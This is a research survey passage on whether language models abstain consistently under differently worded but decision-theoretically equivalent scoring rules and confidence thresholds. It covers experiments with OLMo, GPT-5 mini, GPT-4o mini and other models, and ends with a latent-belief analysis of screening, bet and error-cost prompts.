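The abstention line names a phrase for abstaining and rules out every reply except that phrase and a bare answer. Restricting the format doesn't seem to be enough to raise abstention, since the brevity line in Moon's other prompts lowered it from 20% to 9%. Naming a phrase looks more important, because the permission line, which leaves the format free, raised abstention from 4% to 55%, almost exactly as much as the abstention line did without a rule.

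Naming a phrase can't be the whole explanation either. The point-penalty wording and paraphrase A both name "I don't know", but they produced abstention rates of 24% and 35%, lower than the rate for the permission line without any threshold. Perhaps the large effect requires both a threshold rule and a choice between exactly two replies. This remains a guess, because none of Moon's prompts adds the two-reply restriction without also naming a phrase.

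Other experiments have found that the answer options affect abstention even when the prompt gives no scoring rule. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, asked three models to judge conclusions true or false, then repeated the questions with "Unknown" as a third option. On average, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. The models chose an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" nearly as often, and one model's explanation described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect.

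Ling and colleagues conclude that such abstentions can be an artifact of the prompt, because the models could often answer the same questions once "Unknown" was removed as an option. Their accuracy on those questions was about 66%, against 50% for guessing, but an agent that was 66% sure would still be right to abstain at a 75% threshold. The experiment shows that an extra option changes behavior, but because it stated no penalty for errors, it can't show whether abstaining or answering was the mistake.

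The wording of the abstention option affects how often some models abstain. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models that answer questions about images. In fog that reduced visibility to 7.8 meters, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 85% of questions when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on 53% when it read "I don't know". Two of the other models behaved much the same with either phrase. This is a reason for caution when comparing Moon's "I abstain" and "I don't know" prompts, because the phrase itself could affect abstention, as could the other differences between the prompts.

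Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found that telling models when to abstain affected how often they chose wrong options on multiple-choice mathematics questions more than the size of the penalty did. They removed the correct option from each question and let models pick a remaining option or reply "ABSTAIN". A correct choice nominally earned 4 points. On questions that GPT-5-mini had reliably solved in their original form, it picked a wrong option 13.1% of the time when errors lost half a point and 13.2% when they lost 2 points. With the penalty held at 1 point, the rate was 23.5% if the prompt gave only the scoring and 12.8% if it also told the model to abstain when no listed option was valid.

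Those two instructions are not equivalent, though, because a warning that every option may be wrong is information about the question and should lower a model's confidence in whichever option looks best. The insensitivity to penalty size is also less of a fault than it appears. With 4 points for a correct choice, the three penalties that Kim and Jung used imply confidence thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%, and a model that notices the right answer is missing should abstain at all of them.

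Adding the abstention line can change which model ranks first. Among the four final checkpoints and the eight additional models, OLMo 2 32B had the highest score under the original wording at the 75% threshold. It averaged 0.833 points per question on the credit scale, where abstaining every time earns 0.75. When Moon added the abstention line and kept the payoffs and threshold the same, OLMo 2 32B abstained on 98% of questions and scored 0.752, which put it ninth of the twelve.

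### Which comparisons test equivalence

Adding the brevity line or the abstention line to the original rule changes no payoff, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff should treat the rule the same way in all three prompts. The large gaps between these prompts are therefore failures of invariance. But all three describe the penalty in the same words, so the gaps show sensitivity to the reply format rather than to the description of the stakes.

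The brevity line could also have changed the model's confidence in its answers or how its replies were graded. A model limited to a few words has less room to recall related facts before answering. It also has less room to hedge, and under the original wording the grader counted many hedged replies as abstentions even though the model never said it was abstaining. The brevity line also comes before the question, while the rule comes after it.

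The permission line can't test equivalence, because "if you do not know the answer" doesn't set a threshold. One agent might read it as being less than certain, and another as having no idea.

The original wording and paraphrase B are closer to equivalent descriptions. Both include the 75% threshold and neither specifies a phrase for abstaining, but paraphrase B leaves out the payoffs. Average abstention was 20% under the original and 10% under paraphrase B. An agent that simply follows the stated threshold should abstain equally often under both.

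The point-penalty wording and paraphrase A are the best-matched pair in the table. Both state the 75% threshold, list all three payoffs and offer "I don't know" as the reply. The main difference is that the point-penalty wording deducts 3 points for an error, while paraphrase A gives 0.75 points for abstaining. Mean abstention was 24% with the point-penalty wording and 35% with paraphrase A.

On average, the checkpoints must have changed their decision on at least 11% of the questions, and possibly many more. The deduction or the credit may not have caused the difference. Paraphrase A tells the model to say "I don't know" when its probability is below 75%, while the point-penalty sentence tells it to answer only above 75%. Wording the instruction in terms of abstaining might encourage abstention regardless of the payoffs.

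The original wording and the point penalties also differ in that one uses a credit and the other a deduction. Their averages are close, at 20% and 24%, but only the point-penalty prompt specifies a reply phrase, so the effects of these two differences could be offsetting each other. In their case study of four frontier models, Kalai and colleagues mention that a small check with deductions instead of credits "suggested similar performance". Similar average scores, like similar abstention rates, can occur even when many decisions change.

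These three comparisons all keep 75% in the prompt, so they are weaker tests than comparing a prompt that states only the payoffs with one that states only a threshold.

### One model under eight prompts

Moon provides the stronger comparison for a single model, the final OLMo 3 7B checkpoint. That checkpoint was the untrained baseline in a separate fine-tuning study, which included prompts that state penalties without a threshold.

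| Prompt | Implied threshold | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 37.7% |
| Wrong answers lose 1 point, no threshold stated | 0.5 | 40.4% |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points, no threshold stated | 0.75 | 42.2% |
| Wrong answers lose 4 points, no threshold stated | 0.8 | 45.6% |
| Paraphrase A | 0.75 | 2.4% |
| Paraphrase B | 0.75 | 92.8% |
| Original plus brevity line | 0.75 | 96.8% |
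| Original plus abstention line | 0.75 | 3.0% |

The figures here are shares of questions answered, not abstention rates, and Moon coded the replies with the simple first-sentence rule instead of the grading model. The first row covers 1,000 questions, and the others cover 500 of those. On the 1,000 replies to the original wording, the rule and the grading model disagreed about 207. Many of these disagreements canceled out, so the two abstention rates differed by about 8 points. The 4.5-point gap between the original wording and the pure 3-point penalty is therefore too small to interpret.

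The other gaps are far too large for a coding problem of that size to explain. The pure penalty and paraphrase A both state three payoffs and name "I don't know", but the model answered 42.2% of the questions under the pure penalty and 2.4% under the paraphrase. It must have changed its decision on at least 39.8% of the questions. The two prompts differ in whether they use a deduction or a credit, and in whether they include the threshold and an instruction to abstain below it, so the data don't identify which difference mattered.

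The model answered 42.2% of questions under the pure penalty, which gives payoffs without a threshold, and 92.8% under paraphrase B, which gives a threshold without payoffs. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate this difference, because the penalty prompt names "I don't know" while paraphrase B uses only "Otherwise, abstain", and the other results show that naming a phrase can matter a lot.

The results differed most between paraphrases A and B, which both tell the model to withhold any answer it thinks is less than 75% likely to be right. The model answered almost no questions under one and almost all of them under the other, so at least 90% of its decisions changed. Unlike B, paraphrase A names a reply and lists payoffs, but neither should matter to an agent already following the threshold.

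In the pure-penalty rows, the model answered slightly more questions instead of fewer as the loss for a wrong answer grew from 1 point to 4.

### Decisions that reverse as the threshold rises

If a model has fixed credences and follows the rule, it can switch from answering to abstaining as the threshold rises, but it can never switch back. Moon checked this on 1,000 questions with the original wording at thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The checkpoints broke this pattern on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, with a mean of 13.5%. The three OLMo 3 checkpoints broke it most often, on 30.2% to 40.1% of questions. OLMo 2 broke it least often, on 1.4% to 2.5%, partly because it hardly ever abstained and so had few chances to switch back.

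These figures also depend on how abstentions are coded. Under the first-sentence rule, the OLMo 3 shares rose to between 32.2% and 53.7%, while no other checkpoint's share exceeded 2.3%.

Moon stresses that a reversal isn't necessarily a failure to apply the threshold. Stating the threshold might change the model's credences, and random-looking indecision could also produce reversals. An agent that tossed a coin at each of the five thresholds would show a reversal 81% of the time, because only 6 of the 32 possible sequences never go from abstaining back to answering. If it did this on half of its questions and was perfectly consistent on the rest, its reversal share would be about 41%, close to the highest share Moon found.

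This indecision doesn't explain all of the results. If abstention on the doubtful questions were random at every threshold, the overall abstention rate would stay level or rise as the threshold increased. But on the 500 questions in the wording comparison, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint's abstention rate fell from 80% at a 50% threshold to 68% at a 90% threshold.

Adding the abstention line made reversals rare (0.2% to 7.6% of questions), although Moon checked only three thresholds in this format, which left fewer opportunities for reversals. Abstaining this consistently would be compliant if the model's credence in nearly every answer were below 0.5. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint would need credences that low on 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time, so such low credences wouldn't be absurd. But when Moon asked the same checkpoint how likely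 its answers were to be correct, it reported 90% or more for 93% of them. Either these reports were far above its actual credences, or something other than credence was causing it to abstain.

### Repeated samples, larger models and reasoning

To see how stable the greedy decisions were, Moon also took five random samples per question from the four final checkpoints, using 100 questions and the original wording at 75%. The average abstention rates stayed within 5 points of the greedy ones, but individual decisions were less stable.

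| Final checkpoint | Abstention, greedy | Abstention, sampled | All five samples agree | Two samples would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 69% | 66% | 45% | 22–33% |
| OLMo 2 | 4% | 5% | 82% | 7–11% |
| Tulu 3 | 3% | 8% | 79% | 8–13% |
| SmolLM3 | 12% | 16% | 67% | 13–20% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. If five samples split four to one, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 do. For OLMo 3, the samples split on 55% of questions, so two runs of an identical prompt would disagree on between 22% and 33% of all questions.

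This provides a rough baseline for judging flips between wordings. In a sampled experiment with OLMo 3, a flip rate of 25% between two equivalent prompts would be unremarkable. The change of at least 90% between paraphrases A and B is far above that. For pairs with similar averages, such as the original wording and the point penalties, it is unclear whether flips exceed this baseline, because Moon sampled only the original wording and reports only average rates for the variants, not flips on individual questions.

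These effects may be larger or smaller in other models. The abstention line raised abstention at a 75% threshold by an average of 71 points in the 12 checkpoints, but by only 24 points in Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and 13 points in OLMo 3.1 (32 billion). It raised abstention by 85 points in Qwen3-8B (8 billion), so model size alone doesn't predict the effect. Later evidence on matched decisions covers stronger models.

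Almost none of the models reasoned at length before replying. The main exception was OLMo 3 Think, which Moon tested on 100 questions under the original wording. It abstained on 35% of them at a threshold of 75% and on 38% at 90%. These figures include replies that ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, which made up 17% and 22% of all replies. Without them, abstentions fell from 18% of all replies to 16%, so there is no sign that reasoning made this model follow the threshold. Because the test used only one wording, it doesn't show whether reasoning would make the model's decisions more consistent across wordings.

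Moon tested the two paraphrases, the preprint's point-penalty sentence, and the brevity line only at the 75% threshold. The higher abstention under paraphrase A could mean that it makes models more cautious at every threshold, or that it makes them pay more attention to the number. If the second explanation is right, paraphrase A should lead to fewer abstentions than the point penalties at a low enough threshold. Testing both wordings at 50% and 90% would help tell these explanations apart.

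## Comparing payoff schedules that imply the same threshold

Researchers often vary the payoffs in a prompt to see whether a model becomes more cautious. Such an experiment may also test invariance, even if it wasn't designed to. To check, one can calculate the threshold implied by each set of payoffs and compare how often the model abstained under sets with equal thresholds. Equal thresholds are most likely when the experiment varies two payoffs at once. A larger penalty for errors and a larger credit for abstaining both raise the threshold, so different combinations of the two can produce the same one.

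### Matched payoffs in I-CALM

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *I-CALM*, while looking for prompts that make models withhold their least reliable answers. They gave GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini all 14,267 questions in PopQA, the benchmark that supplied half of Moon's questions. A correct answer always scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored 0 or −1, and "I don't know" scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, for a total of eight payoff schedules. They tested each schedule with the payoffs alone and with five general principles added, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In every prompt, they also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and for a best guess after any "I don't know".

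The implied threshold equals the credit for abstaining when wrong answers carry no penalty, and (1 + credit)/2 when they carry a 1-point penalty. The schedules in two pairs therefore share a threshold, 60% in one pair and 80% in the other. The table gives the share of questions each model abstained on, calculated from the published answer rates.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | GPT-5 mini, payoffs alone | GPT-5 mini, with principles | GPT-4o mini, payoffs alone | GPT-4o mini, with principles |
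|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0.2 | 20% | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.7% | 43.4% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.4 | 40% | 23.6% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 45.5% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.6 | 60% | 26.5% | 37.5% | 37.0% | 43.5% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.2 | 60% | 31.2% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 31.1% | 43.6% | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| 1 / 0 / 0.8 | 80% | 26.3% | 32.8% | 38.6% | 43.8% |
| 1 / −1 / 0.6 | 80% | 31.8% | 40.9% | 38.0% | 45.7% |
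| 1 / −1 / 0.8 | 90% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 38.8% | 45.6% |

In all four comparisons of matched schedules, GPT-5 mini abstained more often when the prompt included a penalty. The gaps were 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points with the payoffs alone, and 3.6 and 8.1 points with the principles. The largest gap means that the model changed its decision on more than 1,100 questions. Each prompt ran only once per question, but independent random variation can't explain gaps this large. Even if every decision were a coin toss, two runs over 14,267 questions would differ by more than 1.2 points only about one time in twenty.

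The penalty also affected GPT-5 mini's abstention more than the threshold did. With no penalty, raising the threshold from 20% to 80% increased abstention by 3 points with the payoffs alone and reduced it by about 1 point with the principles. Adding a penalty while keeping the threshold at 80% had a larger effect in both versions. As a result, the model abstained more at a 60% threshold with a penalty than at an 80% threshold without one, the opposite of what an agent that maximizes expected payoff would do.

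GPT-4o mini came much closer to equal abstention, with gaps of 0.6 to 1.9 points. But when given only the payoffs, it abstained on 35% to 39% of questions under all eight schedules, even though the threshold ranged from 20% to 90%. A model whose abstention rate barely changes with the payoffs will appear invariant under any pair of schedules, whether or not they imply the same threshold.

The published totals give some idea of where GPT-5 mini's extra abstentions fell, though they don't show changes on individual questions. At the 60% threshold with the payoffs alone, it withheld 40.8% of its wrong answers without a penalty and 48.7% with one, but between 9% and 10% of its correct answers in both cases. So the penalty made it abstain more mainly when its best answer was wrong. At the 80% threshold with the principles, the extra abstentions were less selective, because the penalty raised the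 share of wrong answers withheld from 51.8% to 60.4% and the share of correct answers withheld from 6.7% to 16.0%.

The difference in points between matched schedules is small compared with what GPT-5 mini lost by answering questions instead of declining them all. At the 80% threshold with the payoffs alone, it averaged about 0.63 points per question without the penalty and 0.65 with it, after conversion to the same scale. Declining every question would have earned it 0.80 under either schedule.

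### Rewards, penalties and the size of the numbers

Zong and colleagues conclude that models respond far more to the credit for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 48.1% of its wrong answers. Multiplying the penalty by 100 left this figure almost unchanged at 47.4%, while multiplying the credit by 100 increased it to 77.6%.

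But those two changes don't produce equal thresholds. The larger penalty raises the threshold from 70% to about 99.4%. The larger credit makes "I don't know" worth 40 times as much as a correct answer, so answering is never worthwhile, however confident the model is. GPT-5 mini responded too little to both changes, since it should have abstained on nearly every question under the larger penalty and on every question under the larger credit. The comparison is evidence about how much the model responds to changes in payoffs, but it can't test whether the model behaves the same under equivalent schedules. Where the thresholds do match, GPT-5 mini abstained less under the schedule with the larger credit and no penalty than under the one with the smaller credit and a penalty, which is the opposite of what the general conclusion would suggest.

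Mentioning any credit for abstaining did have a large effect. Zong and colleagues also ran prompts that gave the payoffs for correct and wrong answers but not for abstaining. With a 1-point penalty, GPT-5 mini abstained on 15.2% of questions under this prompt. Adding a credit of 0.2 doubled the rate to 31.2%, although the threshold rose only from 50% to 60% if the model had previously assumed that abstaining earned 0. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the threshold to 90% but abstention by only 4 percentage points. The prompts with and without a credit both offered "I don't know" as a reply, so naming that phrase can't explain the jump, though it was one possible explanation for Moon's results.

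In another part of the experiment, Zong and colleagues multiplied every payoff in the schedule 1, −1 and 0.4 by the same number (10, 100 or 1,000), which leaves the threshold unchanged.

| Correct / wrong / abstain | Abstention, payoffs alone | Abstention, with principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 31.1% | 43.6% |
| 10 / −10 / 4 | 36.0% | 45.1% |
| 100 / −100 / 40 | 32.2% | 49.1% |
| 1,000 / −1,000 / 400 | 33.5% | 41.7% |

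They describe the effect of scaling as relatively small, and abstention doesn't rise or fall steadily as the payoffs grow. But abstention rates span 4.9 points in one column and 7.4 in the other, about as much as they differ between matched schedules with and without a penalty. GPT-5 mini seems to react to the particular numbers in the prompt, even when the threshold they imply stays the same.

That makes the penalty effect harder to interpret, because part of each gap could come from the digits 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 rather than from the penalty itself. All four gaps are in the same direction, which favors the penalty as the cause, but four coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. More matched pairs would help, and they are easy to construct. For example, a 2-point penalty with no credit for abstaining gives a threshold of two thirds, as does a credit of 0.67 with no penalty.

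### Changing the presentation and keeping the payoffs

A simpler test keeps the payoffs fixed and changes something else in the prompt. Adding the principles in I-CALM, for example, raised abstention by 4 to 17 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and by 5 to 10 in GPT-4o mini. In Llama 3 8B, which Zong and colleagues tested on a single schedule with a credit for abstaining, the rate rose from 22.5% to 55.3%. These effects are large, but an instruction not to make assumptions without evidence gives a model a reason to abstain that is unrelated to the payoffs. A model that followed it would be right to use a higher threshold.

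The request for a confidence figure is a better example, because it gives no new reason to answer or abstain. When Zong and colleagues removed it from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's abstention rate rose from 44% to 75%, although the stakes were the same. Perhaps having to write down a number changed the model's credences in its answers as well as its decisions.

Kim and Jung kept the scoring rule at 4 points for a correct choice, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and varied only the instruction about when to abstain. They had removed the correct option from each mathematics question. One instruction was to maximize the expected score, another read "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN", and a third read "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN". The table shows how often each model picked a wrong option on questions it had reliably solved in their original form. The other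 replies counted here were all abstentions.

| Model | Maximize expected score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

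The last instruction reduced wrong choices in all six models, but it also implied that the correct answer might be missing, so the decision was not the same as under the other two instructions.

The first two instructions are the better comparison because neither gives any information about the options, but they aren't strictly equivalent. The scoring implies a threshold of only 20%, so a model that is 50% sure should choose an option to maximize its expected score, whereas a model told to abstain when unsure might reasonably do so. On that reading, the second instruction should produce at least as much abstention as the first. It did in three models, but GPT-4.1-mini abstained 7.1 percentage points less often under the second instruction, and the two Gemini models abstained about 1 percentage point less often. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most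 1.4 percentage points, so the drop in GPT-4.1-mini is unlikely to be random, but the drops in the Gemini models could be.

### Separating the decision from the question

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, went further and removed the question. In the ordinary version, they gave a model a four-option multiple-choice question, listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and told it to score as high as possible. In the other version, the model could open one of four boxes, one of which held a prize, or decline, with the same payoffs. To measure how often models declined, they wrote this gamble in 100 ways, with temple doors, game-show curtains or face-down cards in place of the boxes.

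For most payoffs, the gambles and the questions aren't comparable, because the chance of winning a gamble is always 25% while a model's credence in its answer varies from question to question. They are comparable when a wrong answer loses 1 point and both a correct answer and a refusal earn nothing, because refusing is then better at every credence below 1. Under this schedule, models refused 93% to 99% of the gambles but only 6% to 42% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

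Answering would be harmless for a model that was completely certain, but the six models in the study were right on only about 37% to 57% of GPQA questions, so certainty on most questions would have been badly misplaced. The models more likely failed to apply a rule they could follow in isolation. The gambles also provide limited evidence of invariance, since the models made the same choice in nearly all of the 100 stories, but this was an easy case because answering could never gain a point.

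Wu and colleagues then put the question back and divided the task into three steps: answering, estimating the probability of being correct, and deciding whether to submit the answer. With 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, the threshold is 89%. The average score per GPQA question was −3.47 under the ordinary prompt and −3.43 when one prompt listed all three steps. When each step had its own prompt and passed its result to the next, the average rose to −1.31, still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored.

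The payoffs were identical in all three formats, but the models used them differently when the steps were in separate prompts. GPT-4o calculated expected values in 2% of its GPQA replies when the steps shared a prompt and in 98% when they were separate. However, separating the prompts changed more than how the decision was presented. The model chose its answer before it knew the stakes and estimated its confidence after seeing only the letter of that answer, not its reasoning, so its confidence could also have changed.

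For their main experiments, Wu and colleagues wrote each prompt in three ways that were meant to be equivalent. At the same 89% threshold, the ordinary prompt's average score across six models varied only between −3.38 and −3.55 on GPQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied more, from −2.17 to −2.79. Refusing instead of answering wrongly on about 8% of the questions would produce the same difference. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so we can't tell from the scores how many decisions changed, but paraphrasing clearly mattered much less here than separating the steps.

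### Changing how "Unknown" appears

Ling and colleagues stated no payoffs, so their experiment has no implied threshold to match, but it does show how the labels and order of the options affect abstention. When they added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic problems, models chose it on 34.5% of questions. Changing only the labels or the order of the options had small effects by comparison. Replacing the words with the letters A, B and C changed the abstention rate by 1.7 points on average and by 6.3 at most. Moving "Unknown" between first, second and third place changed it by no more than 4.1 points for any model and dataset.

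Several of these comparisons use McNemar's test, which compares how many decisions switched toward abstaining with how many switched toward answering when the prompt changed. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so the null results for renaming the option indicate similar abstention rates but don't measure how often individual decisions changed, which also matters for invariance.

Adding "Unknown" also gave the models information about the problems. In the original datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label when the premises don't determine whether the conclusion is true. A model limited to "true" or "false" can assume that they do, but it can't assume this once "Unknown" is an option. Ling and colleagues interpret the resulting abstentions partly as imitation of a surface pattern. But when they asked the models why they had abstained, the models attributed 94.6% to 100% of cases to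 the problem being unanswerable rather than to their own inability. The models also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems where it was correct. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been mistaken answers to the logic problem rather than decisions not to answer.

### Why results from separate papers don't isolate wording

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 case study tested four frontier models with the abstention-credit wording. Other studies, including Wang and colleagues' RiskEval benchmark, deduct points for errors. Differences between these studies' results at the same threshold are not necessarily caused by the wording.

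GPT-4o mini, which appears in two of the studies above, shows the difficulty of comparing payoff schedules across studies. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, it abstained on about 38% of PopQA questions at an 80% threshold when given only the payoffs. Wu and colleagues tested it on GPQA with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for refusing, which also implies an 80% threshold. Its average score was only 0.06 points higher than under a prompt that didn't mention refusing. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it would have gained that much by refusing 1.5% of the questions if it would have answered all of those wrong, or 3% if it refused at random.

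The I-CALM schedules with and without a penalty produced nearly the same abstention rate in GPT-4o mini when everything else was equal. The model's abstention rate was more than ten times as high in the study that credited abstention as in the one that deducted points, but this gap may have other causes, because the studies also used different questions and prompts. One asked for short facts about sometimes obscure subjects and invited the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The other gave it a science problem with four options and had it write an argument before answering with the letter N to abstain.

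The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues also differ from the models in a penalty-worded study, which further complicates the comparison. A stronger model may be able to answer more questions correctly, which would justify abstaining less at the same threshold. Kalai and colleagues' own small check with deductions avoids this problem by staying within one study, but similar performance does not show whether individual decisions changed. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to give each frontier model the same questions under both rubrics, with the same reply format and grader, and repeat each prompt to measure how many decisions change by chance.

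## Thresholds, bets and error costs as matched decisions

Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models, from small open ones to recent frontier ones, the same cases with the stakes described in three equivalent ways. The models make decisions rather than answer quiz questions. In one task, they read a patient's profile and decide whether to screen the patient for chronic kidney disease.

The threshold wording is an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least, say, 20%. The matching bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease, loses 1 point otherwise, and scores 0 if the model declines it. The error-cost wording makes failing to screen a patient with the disease four times as costly as screening a healthy one. The threshold wording gives no payoffs and the other two give no threshold, so a model can't treat the prompts alike just by following a number they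 all share, as it could in most of Moon's comparisons.

### Why the three wordings match

Let p be the model's credence that the patient has the disease. Accepting the bet gains 4 points with probability p and loses 1 point with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. Declining scores 0, so accepting is better when p is above 1/5, or 20%.

If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 4, screening has an expected cost of 1 − p and not screening has an expected cost of 4p. Screening therefore saves 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 units on average, which matches the bet's expected gain in points. At a credence of 0.25, the bet gains 0.25 points on average and screening saves 0.25 units. At 0.15, the bet loses 0.25 points and screening costs an extra 0.25 units.

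Replacing 4 with r in the same steps gives a threshold of 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used four values of r. The last column of the table rescales each bet so that a win earns 1 point, as a correct answer does in the quiz experiments.

| r | Threshold wording | Bet wording | Error-cost wording | Loss if a win earned 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Act at 33.3% or more | Win 2 or lose 1 | A miss costs 2 false alarms | 0.50 |
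| 4 | Act at 20% or more | Win 4 or lose 1 | A miss costs 4 false alarms | 0.25 |
| 9 | Act at 10% or more | Win 9 or lose 1 | A miss costs 9 false alarms | 0.11 |
| 19 | Act at 5% or more | Win 19 or lose 1 | A miss costs 19 false alarms | 0.05 |

The error-cost calculation assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, but only one of the three task prompts includes this assumption. In the kidney task, a model might count the cost of a screening test even when the test finds the disease. Screening would then cost 1 unit whether or not the patient is ill, and the threshold would be 1/r instead of 1/(r + 1). The difference is negligible when r is 19, but when r is 2 the threshold rises from 33.3% to 50%. Some of the gap between the error-cost wording and the others could therefore come from a reasonable reading of an incomplete prompt.

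### Cases and prompts

The kidney profiles come from a US national health survey. The second task uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which the players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model gets the information one of the other players has and decides whether to vote to eliminate a named player, as if this were the final vote. In the third task, the model reads the materials for two conditions of a survey experiment and decides which condition researchers should prioritize. The uncertain event is that Condition A produced the higher average response.

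Each task has 500 cases, and each case has 16 prompts. Twelve prompts cover the three wordings at four values of r. In another, the model makes the decision with no mention of stakes. In the remaining three, it estimates how likely the event is, using a number in one, one of five ranges in another, and a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" in the third. The nine models are Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

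Every prompt asked the model to reason first and then reply in a fixed format. For decisions, it had to pick one of two listed options. This avoids two problems with the short-answer experiments, where a grader had to judge whether a reply counted as an abstention and some wordings named an option that others left out.

Smolin and Wilder dropped a case for a model if any of the model's 16 replies to it didn't follow the format. For most models, at least 95% of the cases remained in every task, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases and 80% of the forecasting cases remained for Llama 3.1 70B, and 81% of the Werewolf cases remained for Gemma 3 4B. These two models' results may look more orderly than they would have on the full set of cases.

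### One hidden number per case

Smolin and Wilder fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number, z, is meant to account for all 16 replies on a case. This number lies between 0 and 1 and represents the language model's degree of belief that the event is true. The most direct analysis would instead count how often the language model changed its decision between matched prompts.

The reported probability sets the scale of z, because the statistical model assumes that these reports scatter around z and equal it on average. If z is 0.2, for example, the language model might report 15% on one run and 30% on another. The amount of scatter is a parameter estimated from the data. For the strongest language models, the report was a good measure of z. Used alone, it gave more than 90% of the predictive performance obtained from all the other replies on the case.

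Each decision prompt then gets its own logistic curve relating z to the probability of acting. Acting means screening the patient, accepting the bet or choosing the corresponding option in the other tasks. The curves can differ in position and steepness, but all must rise with z. The statistical model treats the 16 replies as independent given z, so in the model any correlation between replies comes only from z.

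Nobody observes z, so the fitting procedure averages over its possible values and picks the curves that make the observed replies most likely. For a new case, it uses some of the replies to infer plausible values of z, then uses those values to predict the other replies. Suppose a language model reports a 12% chance of kidney disease, accepts the bets that win 19 or 9 points, and declines the one that wins 4. If the model follows the stakes, z is probably between 10% and 20%, so the model should screen the patient when the threshold is 5% or 10% but not when it is 20%.

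Decision theory supports the requirement that the curves rise. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent roughly maximizes expected utility, a higher belief in an event must shift its choices toward the actions that do relatively better when the event happens. They tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks with GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Choices clearly shifted this way as the reported probability rose in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. Six others were consistent with a weaker version that lets choices stay flat, and only Llama-4 Scout on childhood fever violated the weaker version too. Wilder explains in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that some restriction is necessary because an observer can make sense of any behavior by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent.

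Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number, which could represent, for example, a language model's tendency to bet more readily on some cases for reasons unrelated to how likely the event is. Neither the second number nor more flexible curves detectably improved predictions. This doesn't rule out a general tendency to avoid betting, because the curves for the bet prompts can account for a tendency that is the same in every case.

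### Reading the threshold from the curve

The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the curve reaches 50%. Suppose that when r is 4, a language model's curve crosses 50% at a belief of 0.2 under the threshold wording and 0.3 under the bet wording, and both curves have a slope of 2 on the logit scale. At a belief of 0.25, the model would screen the patient about 64% of the time but accept the matching bet only about 38% of the time. It follows the 20% instruction under the threshold wording but acts as if the bet required a belief of at least 30%.

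Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds against the instructed ones. Differences between wordings, which measure invariance, are more reliable evidence than distance from the instructed threshold, because that distance also depends on how the language model reports probabilities. If the model reports 30% whenever it acts as though the chance were 20%, all three fitted thresholds will be 30% when r is 4. They would correctly indicate invariance, even though their distance from the instructed 20% would wrongly suggest that the model had not followed the instruction.

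Fitted thresholds also have an advantage over counting changed decisions when models reason before choosing. In a separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities reported for the same case. A model that reasons afresh under each wording can therefore reverse a borderline decision even if the wording has no effect. Such reversals make the fitted curves less steep, but they don't by themselves make the thresholds differ between wordings.

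### Wording effects in weak and strong models

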